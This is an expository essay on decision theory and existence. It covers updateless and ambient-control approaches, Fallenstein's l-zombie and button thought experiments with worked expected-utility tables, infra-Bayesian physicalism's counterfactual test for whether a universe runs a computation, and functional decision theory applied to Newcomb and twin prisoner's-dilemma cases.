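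Dai suggests treating Level IV as "the default setting for a general decision theory", whether or not Tegmark is right. He gives two reasons. The first is that we cannot rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically. The second is that we cannot rule out that we have preferences about the structures themselves, in which case they need not exist physically to matter. Only the second reason makes existence irrelevant. The first is ordinary uncertainty about what exists, and calls for a theory that can handle Level IV if it turns out to be real. In either case, Dai says, the agent would "optimize" whatever parts of mathematics depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

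If every structure exists, the impartial agent's difficulty from the debate about modal realism may return. Any history that P1 would have had if S had returned a different output occurs anyway in another program that has that output written into it. The complete set of histories is therefore the same whatever S returns. Dai's utility function avoids this difficulty because it applies to an ordered list of histories, so it can value a good history more in P1 than in some contrived program. That requires giving programs unequal weights, which leaves open what the weights mean.

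### Controlling something that never changes

It may seem impossible for an agent to do anything about mathematics. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), also by Nesov, explains how it could, by writing Newcomb's problem as a program with no inputs. In simplified form:

- *agent* returns 1 (take one box) or 2 (take both);
- *predictor* is a different program that always returns the same number as *agent*;
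- *world* returns 1,000,000 if *predictor* returns 1 and nothing otherwise, plus 1,000 if *agent* returns 2.

Since *world* has no inputs, its code already determines its output. But the agent does not know that output, and there is one kind of mathematical statement whose truth it can settle by choosing, namely statements about what it returns. It therefore looks for a proof of something like this:

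(agent = 1 → world = 1,000,000) and (agent = 2 → world = 1,000).

When it finds the proof, it returns 1, and *world* then outputs 1,000,000. Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent's influence isn't limited to the place where it acts. If the agent considered only the explicit use of *agent* in the last line of *world*, it would miss its influence through *predictor*.

The agent's reasoning would be the same if *world* were not a program at all. *Notion of preference in ambient control* allows an agent, in principle, to control anything that a set of axioms defines, whether or not it is physical or involves time. The definition stays fixed, and the agent's choice helps determine what it defines. Many definitions, though, pick out the same thing whatever a given agent does. The entry on *Ambient Decision Theory* describes the approach as a variant of updateless decision theory that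 uses first-order logic in place of Dai's mathematical intuition.

*Ambient control of the arithmetical hierarchy* gives a more exotic example, Chaitin's constant, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts. It is as definite a number as pi, but the agent's own program is one of those it covers, so some of its digits depend on what that program does.

We can speak of "control" here even though no number ever changes, just as people still decide what to do under determinism, where the future never changes either. Ambient control treats Suzie's bet in the same way. In a deterministic world-program that runs her decision procedure, the past and the laws determine that she lowers her hand exactly when the procedure returns "lower". She therefore takes Bet 2, as Jeffrey's theory also advises. Ambient control gives this result without choosing between a different past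 and different laws.

### Existence as what one may care about

In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, Dai suggested that if something exists, one can care about it without being irrational, for instance by having a term for it in one's utility function. He was unsure whether this is all that "exists" means, or whether existence is more fundamental and explains why caring is rational.

The first option would be a real alternative to the causal tests. People can care about the departed crew, a galaxy that shares only an early cause with us and perhaps isolated universes, so all of these could exist regardless of causal links. But the option has trouble with the archivist's table. In both columns, the archivist can rationally care whether the crew are alive and can have the same utility function, yet the crew exist in only one. A defender could say that the test applies to whole worlds rather than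 their inhabitants. Then the archivist's utility function still has to value P1's history above P2's when the school gets the money, because only P1 contains living speakers, and E!x expresses that difference.

The second option is more modest and more plausible. It states a consequence of existing but leaves open whether someone can also rationally care about things that don't exist. Dai's 2009 post seems to require that possibility, since it allows preferences about structures that don't physically exist.

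Another participant in the discussion proposed that saying X exists means that the experiences which led one to include X in one's model of the world will keep reliably predicting later experiences in a wide range of situations. Dai objected that an agent following updateless theory might have no memory, and so no notion of past and future experiences, yet it still seems meaningful to ask such an agent what exists. A further objection was that two theories can predict exactly the same experiences and disagree about what exists. For example, once a ship is out of contact, "the crew are alive" and "the ship broke up before they were born" predict the same experiences for people at home. A defender of the predictive account can still prefer the theory that fits what we know of similar ships, but the archivist wants to know whether there are speakers, not which model has worked best.

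Someone else proposed that "Fs exist" means that the set of Fs is not empty, which is close to Frege's analysis. The reply was that "not empty" just means that at least one F exists.

### Is this only a notation?

When the agent cares about each world separately, Dai's formula selects the same action whether a weight of 0.9 measures a belief or a degree of concern. Caring about unreal worlds could therefore be read as a formal trick, and the list P1, P2, … as just candidates for the one real world.

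In counterfactual mugging, someone who thinks only one world is real and has seen the coin land tails knows that the heads world isn't real. If the weights are that person's current beliefs, the heads world gets zero weight and paying wastes $100. To justify paying, they must either care about the heads world although it isn't real, or have some reason to act on beliefs they no longer hold.

A theory of ambient control identifies what depends on an agent's decision, but the agent's preferences determine which of those things matter. Countless abstract quantities depend on what a person does, such as whether the number of eyes they have open is odd, and hardly anyone cares about these for their own sake. Many people care only about real things. They can use Dai's formula, but they must decide which programs describe something real before they can write down U, so they still face the question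 of existence when they define their utility function.

Cole Wyeth raises further doubts in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). He suspects that belief in the mathematical multiverse comes from mistaking one's tools for reality. In his view, agents reason about many possible computations to succeed in the one real universe. He cannot rule the multiverse out, but doubts that any agent with limited computing power could form preferences over it. If some did, he expects agents that cared only about our universe to outcompete them here.

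The last point is a prediction about which agents will be common, and doesn't show that other agents are irrational. The point about limited computing power is more serious. Dai can say that an agent may ignore every structure that doesn't depend on its choice, but the agent has to find out which structures those are, and Dai offers only the unexplained mathematical intuition for doing so.

Another possible argument for the multiverse is its simplicity. Tegmark observes that a very short program can list all the whole numbers, while specifying a typical number n takes about log₂ n bits. Similarly, a collection of universes may have a shorter description than one of its members. But he also says that specifying which universe we are in adds back the missing information. Anyone who wants to predict what they will observe needs that information, so for them the simpler theory shortens the full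 description very little.

### Worlds that could not have been

Some of the worlds in these calculations are impossible. If the agent in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem returns 1, then "agent = 2" is mathematically false, and in logic a false statement implies everything. So "if agent = 2, then world = 1,000" and "if agent = 2, then world = 5,000,000,000" are both true.

Nesov's answer is that the agent normally cannot prove the second statement before it decides, because it does not yet know what it will return. The possible worlds it considers appear consistent, although all but one contain a hidden contradiction. If the agent did prove in advance that it would return 1, it could then prove that returning 2 yields five billion, and would return 2, contradicting its own proof. A commenter mentions a rule to prevent this, under which the agent immediately performs any act it proves it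 will not perform. As long as its reasoning is sound, it will never find such a proof. The rule keeps the agent from acting on absurd implications, but it relies on the agent's ignorance and doesn't explain why "world = 1,000" is the right description of what would have happened.

The difficulty is harder to avoid in a variant of counterfactual mugging where Omega uses the parity of the millionth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin, with "even" replacing heads. An agent that has never calculated the digit might reasonably assign a probability of one half to each parity, and so favour a policy of paying. The digit is 1, which is odd, so Omega asks for the $100. An agent that keeps its early mathematical beliefs, as Wyeth understands Dai's theory to require, will pay.

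Wyeth objects that such an agent "may follow a stupid strategy forever" because it was once wrong about mathematics. In the strongest form of the theory, the agent reasons from an even earlier point, before it was built, when it knew nothing about the universe, because others may study its program when deciding whether to create it. Wyeth would rather agents commit using everything they currently know, though he admits that an agent free to rewrite itself from the moment of its creation would have many of the same problems.

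With a coin, the heads world was at least possible. But there is no possible world where the millionth digit of pi is even, so the proposition that it is even is the empty set. Without such a world, there is no domain D(w) and E!x has no truth value. The agent still needs a utility for what Omega would do if the digit were even in order to compare paying with refusing.

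## When the agent's own existence depends on its policy, 2014 to 2021

Most theories of choice let agents take their own existence for granted and ignore worlds where they don't exist. This is less safe in a case like the founder's, where a person comes to exist only if the founder predicts that they would keep a burdensome promise, because the person's policy helps determine which worlds contain them. Benja Fallenstein examined such cases in LessWrong posts in 2014 and concluded that agents should choose without relying on the fact that they exist.

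### Experiences that nothing realises

Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. Fallenstein's "l-zombie", short for "logical zombie", has no body. It is a program that is never run, but if it were, it would compute a human's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am". If experience requires a physical process, nobody has the experiences that the program describes, although they are mathematically possible.

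Fallenstein doubted that there are any l-zombies. If space is infinite, every physically possible brain probably exists somewhere, and the other levels of Tegmark's multiverse would add more brains. But nobody can be certain of this, so how people should reason if l-zombies are common still matters.

Suppose the universe is so small that most possible human experiences never occur. An l-zombie's program includes the inference "I have experiences, so I exist", but the conclusion is false. If that were a reason for real people to distrust the same inference, they would have to conclude that they are almost certainly l-zombies, since most possible people are. Fallenstein could not accept this, and instead judged the inference by what happens if everyone's reasoning includes it. The l-zombies' conclusions are then false, but nobody ever thinks them, so every such conclusion that someone actually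 reaches is true.

Several commenters thought that even this conceded too much, because an l-zombie never infers anything. One compared it to a pocket calculator that nobody switches on. The calculator *would* give 15 for 6 + 9, but it never does, so anyone who is thinking can rule out being an l-zombie. Another replied that a decision procedure has an output whether or not anyone runs it, just as pi has a googolth digit that nobody has worked out. These remarks are compatible. The first gives thinkers a good reason to believe that they exist, and the second becomes important when someone else acts on what the output would be.

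### When a predictor acts on an unrealised decision

Fallenstein's defence of "I have experiences, so I exist" assumes that an l-zombie's mistakes do no harm, but a predictor can make them harmful. Suppose Omega tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega tells the person so and asks them to choose whether Omega will destroy humanity or create an AI that will benefit it. If it lands tails, Omega asks nothing, predicts what the person would have chosen after heads, and does the opposite.

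| Policy after heads | Tails (999 in 1,000) | Heads (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the AI | Omega destroys humanity | Omega creates the AI |
| Choose destruction | Omega creates the AI | Omega destroys humanity |

Someone who hears "heads" and reasons "I am experiencing this, so the coin really landed heads" will choose the AI. But if the coin lands tails, the program for a person hearing "heads" is an l-zombie containing the same reasoning, so Omega predicts the same choice and destroys humanity. Under the prior, a policy of choosing destruction saves humanity with probability 999 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a policy of choosing the AI.

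This has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, where an agent can pay to benefit a world that its evidence rules out. In 2010 Fallenstein thought the only reason to act this way was that an agent who expected such a case would want to rewrite itself beforehand. That reason does not apply in a variant where Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple if the coin had landed tails. Everybody has always been able to see that the star is not purple, so nobody ever had a motive to commit to choosing destruction. Fallenstein at first concluded that people in this variant should choose the AI, but had reversed this view by 2014. The argument for choosing the AI assumes that the people who see an ordinary star are real, but they would reason the same way if they were not.

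Fallenstein advised people to choose destruction and be deeply sad about it, rather than feel as though they had probably saved humanity. A real person would be there to feel cheerful about the choice only if the coin landed heads, and that person would be cheerful just before humanity's destruction. On this view, people can still use "I have experiences, so I exist" to learn what the world is like, but it should not guide their choices. This division is uncomfortable because people normally form beliefs about the world in order to act on them. Someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging can choose the AI here for the same reason.

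Some commenters doubted that Omega could predict a person's decision without creating that person, as the example requires. One argued that anyone who worked out, question by question, what a program would say in a long conversation would in effect have run the program. Another replied that predicting a single decision doesn't necessarily require that much detail. Someone who has seen a program double 1, 5 and 100 can predict that it will double 10,000 without running it or reading its code.

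### Three rules and a button

Fallenstein's other argument uses a case where updating on one's own existence leads to a plainly bad choice. A simplified version replaces the original's severe penalty with a small one.

Omega wakes a person from a long suspension. While they were asleep, humanity either survived or died out, with equal probability. Survival has a utility of 1,000 and extinction 0. Omega has predicted whether the person would press a certain button if they had it, and is wrong 1 per cent of the time. It gives them the button only if humanity survived and it predicted a press, or if humanity died out and it predicted no press. Pressing the button only reduces the person's utility by 1.

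The existence function e(w, π) is 1 if there is an observer at w who has the button when the policy is π, and 0 otherwise. This function is narrower than the existence predicate E!x, which is true of the person at every world because Omega wakes them whatever happened, whereas someone has received the button at only some worlds. Fallenstein also allowed values between 0 and 1, for observers who are only partly real or who make the observation only with some probability.

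| World | Prior | If the policy is to press | If the policy is not to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives, forecast right | 0.495 | e = 1, utility 999 | e = 0, utility 1,000 |
| Humanity survives, forecast wrong | 0.005 | e = 0, utility 1,000 | e = 1, utility 1,000 |
| Humanity dies out, forecast right | 0.495 | e = 0, utility 0 | e = 1, utility 0 |
| Humanity dies out, forecast wrong | 0.005 | e = 1, utility −1 | e = 0, utility 0 |

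Fallenstein compared three ways of scoring a policy. All the sums run over the worlds w, and P is the prior.

- Naive updating takes the average utility at worlds where the observer exists: N(π) = Σ P(w) e(w, π) U(w, π) ÷ Σ P(w) e(w, π).
- The pseudo-Bayesian rule keeps the prior, but counts every world without the observer as worth 0: B(π) = Σ P(w) e(w, π) U(w, π).
- The updateless rule leaves e out: V(π) = Σ P(w) U(w, π).

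The updateless rule comes from *SUDT*, which presents a toy version of Dai's theory for problems about an agent's own existence.

Naive updating gives (0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1) / 0.5 = 989 for the policy of pressing and (0.005 × 1,000) / 0.5 = 10 for the policy of not pressing. The updateless rule also includes the worlds where nobody has the button.

| | Press | Do not press |
|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 989 | 10 |
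| Pseudo-Bayesian rule | 494.5 | 5 |
| Updateless rule | 499.5 | 500 |

The first two rules favour pressing by a wide margin. An agent who follows naive updating reasons that if they press, Omega probably forecast a press, and since they have the button, humanity must have survived. But pressing cannot save anyone, because humanity survives in half the cases whatever the agent's policy is. The policy affects only in which half the agent is offered the button, and whether they pay the cost.

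One commenter defended pressing, arguing that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should also press the button. Another replied by asking what each person should commit to in advance. Committing to take one box leads the predictor to put a million dollars in it, but committing to press the button leaves humanity's chances unchanged and loses 1 whenever Omega offers the button. This answer seems sufficient, and it shows that taking one box does not require naive updating.

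Fallenstein concluded more generally that trying to update is hopeless when an agent's choice can affect whether it exists, but the button example is not enough to establish this. Naive updating gives the same values here as Jeffrey's theory does once the person has the button. A follower of Lewis's causal theory can also update and still not press, because pressing makes the outcome worse by 1 whether or not humanity survived. That same person would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so anyone who wants to reject all updating still has to rely on that more disputed case.

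### When naive updating and the pseudo-Bayesian rule agree

Fallenstein introduced the pseudo-Bayesian rule to test whether the problem came from the specific formula used in naive updating. The rule treats updating as a change in what an agent cares about rather than what it believes. An agent who follows it can still consider a world possible if they don't exist there, but they don't care what happens in it.

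In the button case this makes no difference, for a simple reason. Let Z(π) = Σ P(w) e(w, π) be the total prior probability that the observer exists under policy π. Then, as long as Z(π) is not zero,

N(π) = B(π) ÷ Z(π).

If Z(π) has the same positive value c for every policy, naive updating divides every pseudo-Bayesian score by c. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the two rules choose the same policy. In the button case, the policy changes where the observer exists but not the probability that they exist, which is 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5 whether or not they press.

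The condition also holds whenever e does not depend on the policy, as in ordinary decisions. If the policy also has no effect in worlds without the observer, those worlds add the same amount to every policy's updateless score, and all three rules agree. In counterfactual mugging, the coin alone determines whether anyone sees tails, so the first two rules agree, but the updateless rule differs because the policy affects what happens after heads.

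Fallenstein mentions one other repair, which discards a world only if the observer would be absent from it under *every* policy. Each world in the button table includes the observer under one of the two policies, so this rule discards nothing and gives the right answer. But it makes the agent's beliefs depend on which acts are available. If someone welded the button in place, not pressing would be the only policy left, and the agent would discard the two worlds where that policy brings no offer. Losing the option to press, which was not worth taking anyway, would lower the agent's probability that humanity survived from 50 per cent to 1 per cent (0.005 ÷ 0.5).

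### The zero point of utility

The pseudo-Bayesian rule has a further problem when a policy affects whether the agent comes to exist. The choice of zero for utilities normally doesn't matter, because adding the same number k to every outcome raises every policy's expected utility by k and leaves their ranking unchanged. Under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, adding k raises the score of π by k × Z(π). If two policies give the agent different probabilities of existing, their scores rise by different amounts, and their order can change.

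In the founder's case, suppose the forecasts are perfect, and the person who might come to exist values the world at 5 if they exist and keep the promise, and at 8 if they never exist. The pseudo-Bayesian rule leaves out worlds where the person doesn't exist, so it scores keeping the promise at 5 and breaking it at 0, and favours keeping it. Subtracting 10 from both utilities gives −5 and −2, which express the same preferences, but the rule now scores keeping at −5 and breaking at 0, and favours breaking. The updateless rule favours breaking on either scale, by 8 to 5 or by −2 to −5. Naive updating cannot score the policy of breaking at all, since that would require dividing by zero.

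To use the pseudo-Bayesian rule, an agent therefore has to assign a value to not existing. Fallenstein could find no such value in ordinary updating, which drops the worlds that the evidence rules out. If the rule was supposed to be a mathematical device for updating, it requires a value judgment that updating does not.

Someone might instead mean it literally and care nothing about worlds without themselves. In that case e(w, π)U(w, π) is their real utility function, and they can apply the updateless rule to it and press the button. Fallenstein thought hardly anyone has such preferences. Someone who did would have to be indifferent to what happens to a person who was exactly like them until five seconds ago and then did not receive the button.

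### Caring less about worlds without oneself

Dai asked in a comment whether an agent might fall between these extremes, caring less about worlds where it does not exist as a conscious observer without being completely indifferent to them. Dai's example was a counterfactual mugging in which the payment is still $100 but the reward is only $101. A fully updateless agent should pay, since 0.5 × 101 is slightly more than 0.5 × 100, but an agent that gives the other world a little less weight should not.

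The weight on worlds without the observer, λ, ranges from 0 for no concern to 1 for full concern. The agent in Dai's example should pay only if λ is above 100/101, or about 0.99. With the usual reward of $10,000, any λ above 0.01 is enough. This weighting suits people who would pay for a large reward but not for a tiny advantage.

The same discount gives a bad result in the button case. Pressing is now worth 494.5 + 5λ and not pressing is worth 5 + 495λ, so not pressing is better only if λ is above about 0.999. An agent who discounts worlds without the observer by even 1 per cent will press a button that does nothing. Because the discount applies to everything in those worlds, including humanity's survival, it gives the agent a reason to be present wherever things are going well.

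Dai also suggested dividing the utility function into a part concerning other people, which stays the same whatever the agent observes, and a part concerning oneself, which depends on what the agent observes. This handles the button correctly. Humanity's survival adds 500 to the value of either policy, so the policies differ only in the personal cost of pressing. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who wants the money for themselves would refuse to pay, while one who plans to give it all away would pay. The proposal is promising, but it relies on a clear division between the two kinds of concern, and many things people care about, such as a friendship, belong to both.

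Another commenter doubted that "really existing" has any deep significance, since people in a universe that didn't really exist would have all the same evidence that it did. The commenter said that if an agent's preferences depend on its own existence, the versions of the agent on the two sides of Omega's coin want different things and can settle the conflict by bargaining. If its preferences don't depend on its existence, there is no obvious reason why its choice should depend on it.

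### Which computations a universe runs

Fallenstein had no general rule for deciding whether a physical process realises the experience a program describes, and called this a weak point of the view. A commenter noted that, with a contrived enough encoding, someone could interpret the random motion of molecules in a cup of tea as a run of any program. Without a rule that excludes the tea, e(w, π) could be 1 for every observer at nearly every world.

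Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, offered such a rule as part of a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. A standard idealised agent describes everything in terms of its own actions and observations. It treats its own existence as an axiom, so the fact that a theory such as evolution explains how the agent came to exist cannot count in that theory's favour. Kosoy and Appel's agent starts with a description of the whole universe and then looks for itself there.

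The theory uses these objects:

- Γ is a set of "computational universes". Each member, γ, assigns an output to every program under consideration.
- Φ is a set of possible physical universes, each with its whole history.
- A hypothesis is a joint belief about both, which can link them. For example, it can say that the number on a computer's screen matches the output of the program it is running.
- α is a subset of Γ. It contains all the computational universes that are consistent with what happens physically.

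Most members of Γ are mathematically impossible because they assign the wrong output to some program. The theory can therefore represent the millionth digit of pi as even, although it is odd in every possible world.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later development of the theory, illustrates α with the product 7 × 9. If every member of α assigns it the answer 63, the physical universe "instantiates" that computation. If some members assign it 16 and others 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

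The test for whether a universe runs a program is counterfactual. Kosoy explained it informally in an interview (Filan 2022, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*). One supposes first that the program returned 0, then that it returned 1, and compares the physical universe in the two cases. If it looks the same in both, there is no reason to say that the universe runs the program. If the two cases have no physical state in common, the universe certainly runs it.

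Between these extremes, the answer is a probability. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program returns 0, and with probability 0.2 if it returns 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for a dark one, or 0.3 in total. We can think of the lamp as following the program with probability 0.7, and otherwise following an unrelated process that lights it two-thirds of the time. This gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 in the second. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a single program with two possible outputs, the probability that the universe does not run it is at most the overlap, here 0.3.

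The test excludes the cup of tea, because its molecules would move the same way whatever the program's output. It also lets agents locate themselves. Suppose a hypothesis implies that the universe would look different depending on which hand an agent would raise on seeing a red room. Then the universe runs the agent's program with a red room as input. On this theory, that is what it means for the agent to exist and see a red room. Under the test, the number of copies of an agent with the same history has no meaning. Kosoy defends this by asking whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, contains one mind or two.

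This theory needs more than ordinary probabilities because, as Kosoy says in the discussion below the post, with them the test would count more or less every program as running. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses a *set* of probability distributions, without treating any as more likely than the others, and judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. It can leave a program's output completely open while comparing what would follow from each possible output.

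### L-zombies under the counterfactual test

Under Kosoy and Appel's test, the supposed l-zombies in Fallenstein's most troublesome examples are not l-zombies, because their decisions can affect the world. When Omega's coin lands tails, Omega creates the AI or destroys humanity depending on what the person would have decided after hearing "heads". The physical universe therefore looks very different depending on the program's output, so by this test the universe runs the program.

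The button case becomes simpler too. If Omega's forecasts are perfect, the person's policy determines whether Omega hands over the button, whether or not humanity survived, so the universe runs the decision in both cases. If e records whether the universe runs the decision, e is 1 everywhere, and under all three rules pressing scores 499.5 and not pressing scores 500.

This has a drawback, however. Fallenstein assumed that Omega could make a confident guess without anyone having the experience. On Kosoy and Appel's view, a reliable enough guess already makes the computation part of the universe, even if no brain or computer ever runs it. Physical dependence is a reasonable test of whether a decision matters, but it is less clear that it is a test of whether anyone feels anything.

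Kosoy and Appel's agent also chooses a policy in advance, as updateless theory recommends. But they hold the agent responsible for its response to a history only if the universe has also run the agent at every earlier stage of that history. Without this restriction, the agent would be responsible for what its copies do even when someone runs them with a memory of an experiment that never took place. It could then never trust its own memory, and so could never learn anything. Kosoy and Appel call this definition of responsibility tentative.

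The restriction seems to distinguish the two versions of Omega's coin. In the ordinary version, the person has the same past whether the coin lands heads or tails, so they are responsible for the decision that Omega forecasts. In the other version, Omega would have turned Alpha Centauri purple a million years ago if the coin were going to land tails, so someone who grew up seeing an ordinary star never lives that life in the tails world. Unless Omega's forecast simulates that whole life, the agent is not responsible for the decision there and should choose the AI, as Fallenstein had thought in 2010.

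### Preferences over computations

Kosoy and Appel call an agent that follows their theory a physicalist agent. It has preferences about which computations the universe runs and what they output, but not about physical states as such, because different hypotheses describe those states in different terms, such as atoms or quantum fields. Kosoy accepts the consequence that a simulation of something is as valuable as the thing itself. For example, a classical universe that simulates a quantum one can be exactly as valuable as a quantum universe that simulates a classical one.

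For the archivist, the departed crew exist if the universe runs the computations that make up their lives. The test does not require those computations to have any causal link to the archivist, so the crew count just as they did under E!x. A hypothesis can also describe a disconnected spacetime with speakers of the lost language. But the test assumes a complete physical universe is already given, so it determines which computations exist in that universe and leaves open which physical universe is actual.

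The 2021 theory severely constrains preferences through what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, which says that running more computations can never make things worse, other things being equal. Suppose an agent cares only about its own experience of a red room and a green room. It may prefer red to green, but it must rank having both experiences at least as high as having either one alone, and either one at least as high as having neither.

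The constraint arises because, under the test, a hypothesis can imply that a program is running but never that it is not, since a more detailed description of the universe might reveal further computations. Kosoy's example is that structures smaller than any known field might encode a great many suffering people. Suppose an agent wants a certain program not to run, and assigns a loss of 5 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The program might run under every policy, so the agent's worst-case loss is always 5 and the preference has no effect on its choices.

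The pseudo-Bayesian rule required agents to give a value to not existing. The monotonicity principle does this for a selfish agent by making non-existence the worst outcome. For an agent that cares about the world at large, the principle makes the destruction of everything the worst outcome and implies that adding a separate world is never bad, however miserable its inhabitants. An archivist bound by this principle could not prefer that the ship had broken up, even if the departed crew led lives of constant agony.

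Most people do have preferences of this kind, as Kosoy and Appel acknowledge. They consider several replies. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, something may be wrong with the theory, people who seem to prefer death to a terrible life may just be giving some probability to an afterlife, or we could accept the principle's strange consequences. Doubting the theory is the most natural reply, since nothing about the idea that people are computations suggests that more of them must always be better.

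*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the constraint. The original method never rules out that further programs are running, whereas the new one starts with the possibilities in which physics reveals as little about computation as the hypothesis allows. The new method can therefore imply that a program is not running, and an agent can prefer that outcome.

The drawback is that learning something can now introduce a possibility that the agent had excluded. Suppose Γ has two members, 1 and 2, and there is only one possible physical state. An agent who doesn't know which member is correct concludes that no physical fact depends on it, so α must be {1, 2}. If the agent then learns that 1 is correct, α becomes {1}, which the agent had ruled out. Learning should narrow the possibilities, and the original method never has this defect.

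Both versions also make existence depend partly on what the agent believes. If a hypothesis already includes a fact about a computation, that fact counts as physically present under the test, whatever the universe is like. Kosoy says the universe always counts as running 2 + 2, for example. An archivist who knew enough mathematics to work out a possible crew member's every response might have to say that the universe runs that person's life, even if the ship broke up.

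Kosoy and Appel raise this problem themselves. They reply that an agent who knows a mathematical fact is also part of the universe, so the fact is present in the universe, in the agent's state, and other agents should agree that it is. This makes the test less subjective, but it counts the archivist's knowledge of how someone would live as an instance of that life. An archivist who wants to know whether the language is still alive needs to distinguish that knowledge from the life itself.

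## Influence beyond causal reach: predictors and copies, 2017 to 2026

In Fallenstein's cases, a predictor makes distant events depend on a person's policy. A copy of the person can create the same kind of dependence without predicting anything. Suppose two identical deterministic agents sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect without hearing from the other. Each cares only about her own winnings:

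| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent $1,000 more whatever her twin does, just as taking both boxes does in Newcomb's problem. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. Neither agent's act affects the other's, so a causal decision theorist defects. Her twin does too, and each gets $1,000, when both would have received $1 million if they had cooperated.

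In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use this case to introduce a rival theory. A functional decision theorist treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Both agents compute the same function, so each gets $1,000,000 if it returns "cooperate" and $1,000 if it returns "defect". She therefore cooperates. In effect, she treats both acts as depending on a single node and chooses its value.

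Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agents to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on it, which is a form of logical dependence. Even calculators built by two civilisations with no causal link would show the same sum.

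Evidential theory also favours cooperating, because cooperating is good evidence that the twin cooperates. To separate the theories, Yudkowsky and Soares use an imaginary lesion that makes its carriers love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1 per cent risk of the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. On the standard version of evidential theory, someone who would enjoy smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional theorist smokes, because the lesion does not compute her decision function and she therefore assumes the same risk whether she smokes or abstains.

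They support this distinction by asking what a causal theorist would want to commit to in advance. Before Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast, she would gladly commit to taking one box, but in the smoking lesion problem she would gain nothing by committing not to smoke. That is a good reason to treat predictors and lesions differently when making commitments, but it does not show that someone who made no commitment should take one box.

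### Controlling a distant copy

Joe Carlsmith has used the twin case to argue that people can "control" events with which they have no causal contact. Suppose your copy is in an identical room light years away and will do whatever you do. You seem free to draw anything on your wall, such as a demon kitten eating a windmill, and whatever you draw also appears on the copy's wall.

A causal theorist can object that you do not control your copy's drawing, because the program you both run had already settled it. But the program had also settled your own drawing, which most people would say you control. If determinism is compatible with that control, then the program's having settled the copy's drawing does not show that you lack control over it.

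Both drawings vary with how you decide, but only your own also varies with how your hand happens to move. If a cosmic ray made your hand slip, your drawing would change and the copy's would not.

Nate Soares finds the case less surprising than Carlsmith does. He takes "you" to refer to everything that runs your mind, so when you decide, both bodies move. But he adds that matching drawings require a copy of your whole mind in very similar surroundings. It is much easier to find someone who would make the same choice as you in one limited problem, such as whether to cooperate, but would draw something else. This kind of control will therefore usually extend only to a single decision, not to the rest of what the other person does.

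### Which node to change

The slip of the hand shows that it matters which part of an agent we imagine changing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this by adding a second layer of nodes to a causal graph. Each ordinary variable V has a mechanism, Ṽ, that determines how V depends on the variables that point to it. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, D̃. When there is only one decision, this rule is the agent's policy.

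Let P be the prediction in Newcomb's problem and U the agent's utility. Leaving out the mechanism for U, the graph has two routes to U:

D̃ → D → U

D̃ → P̃ → P → U

The predictor's method responds to the agent's rule, so P̃ comes after D̃, but no arrow runs from D to P. In the calculations below, E[U | …] is the expected utility given what follows the bar, and "do" marks an intervention:

- An evidential theorist calculates E[U | D = d]. The act is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction.
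- A causal theorist calculates E[U | do(D = d)]. Setting D cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the act no longer gives any information about the prediction.
- A functional theorist calculates E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. Setting the rule changes U along both routes.

The reach of a choice depends on whether we treat it as choosing an act, D, or a rule, D̃. The only descendant of D is U, but D̃ also has the prediction as a descendant.

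The theories also differ in how they treat observations. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it forecasts that the agent would see it and take that box alone. Causal and evidential theorists take account of what they see, so they take both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty. MacDermott and colleagues put these theorists' expected winnings at $11,000, compared with $990,010 for someone whose rule is to take only the second box when it contains the million. A functional theorist follows that rule because she evaluates it without conditioning on what she sees.

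The second layer also keeps such problems consistent. If the predictor had to forecast the act itself, an agent could take one box exactly when the million was missing, which would make every forecast wrong. The act and the prediction would depend on each other, so the graph would contain a loop. Making the prediction depend on the rule instead avoids this loop.

With twins, there are two ways to understand a change in an agent's rule. Both agents' rules come from the same source code, S. Changing D̃ could mean changing the physical result of running that code in one room. The twin's rule, T̃, would then stay the same, and the graph would be D̃ ← S → T̃. Or it could mean changing what the code produces wherever it runs, which gives an arrow from D̃ to T̃. MacDermott and colleagues call the second graph a logical-causal model, and functional theory uses it. They combine these options into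 six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Functional, conditioning on observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
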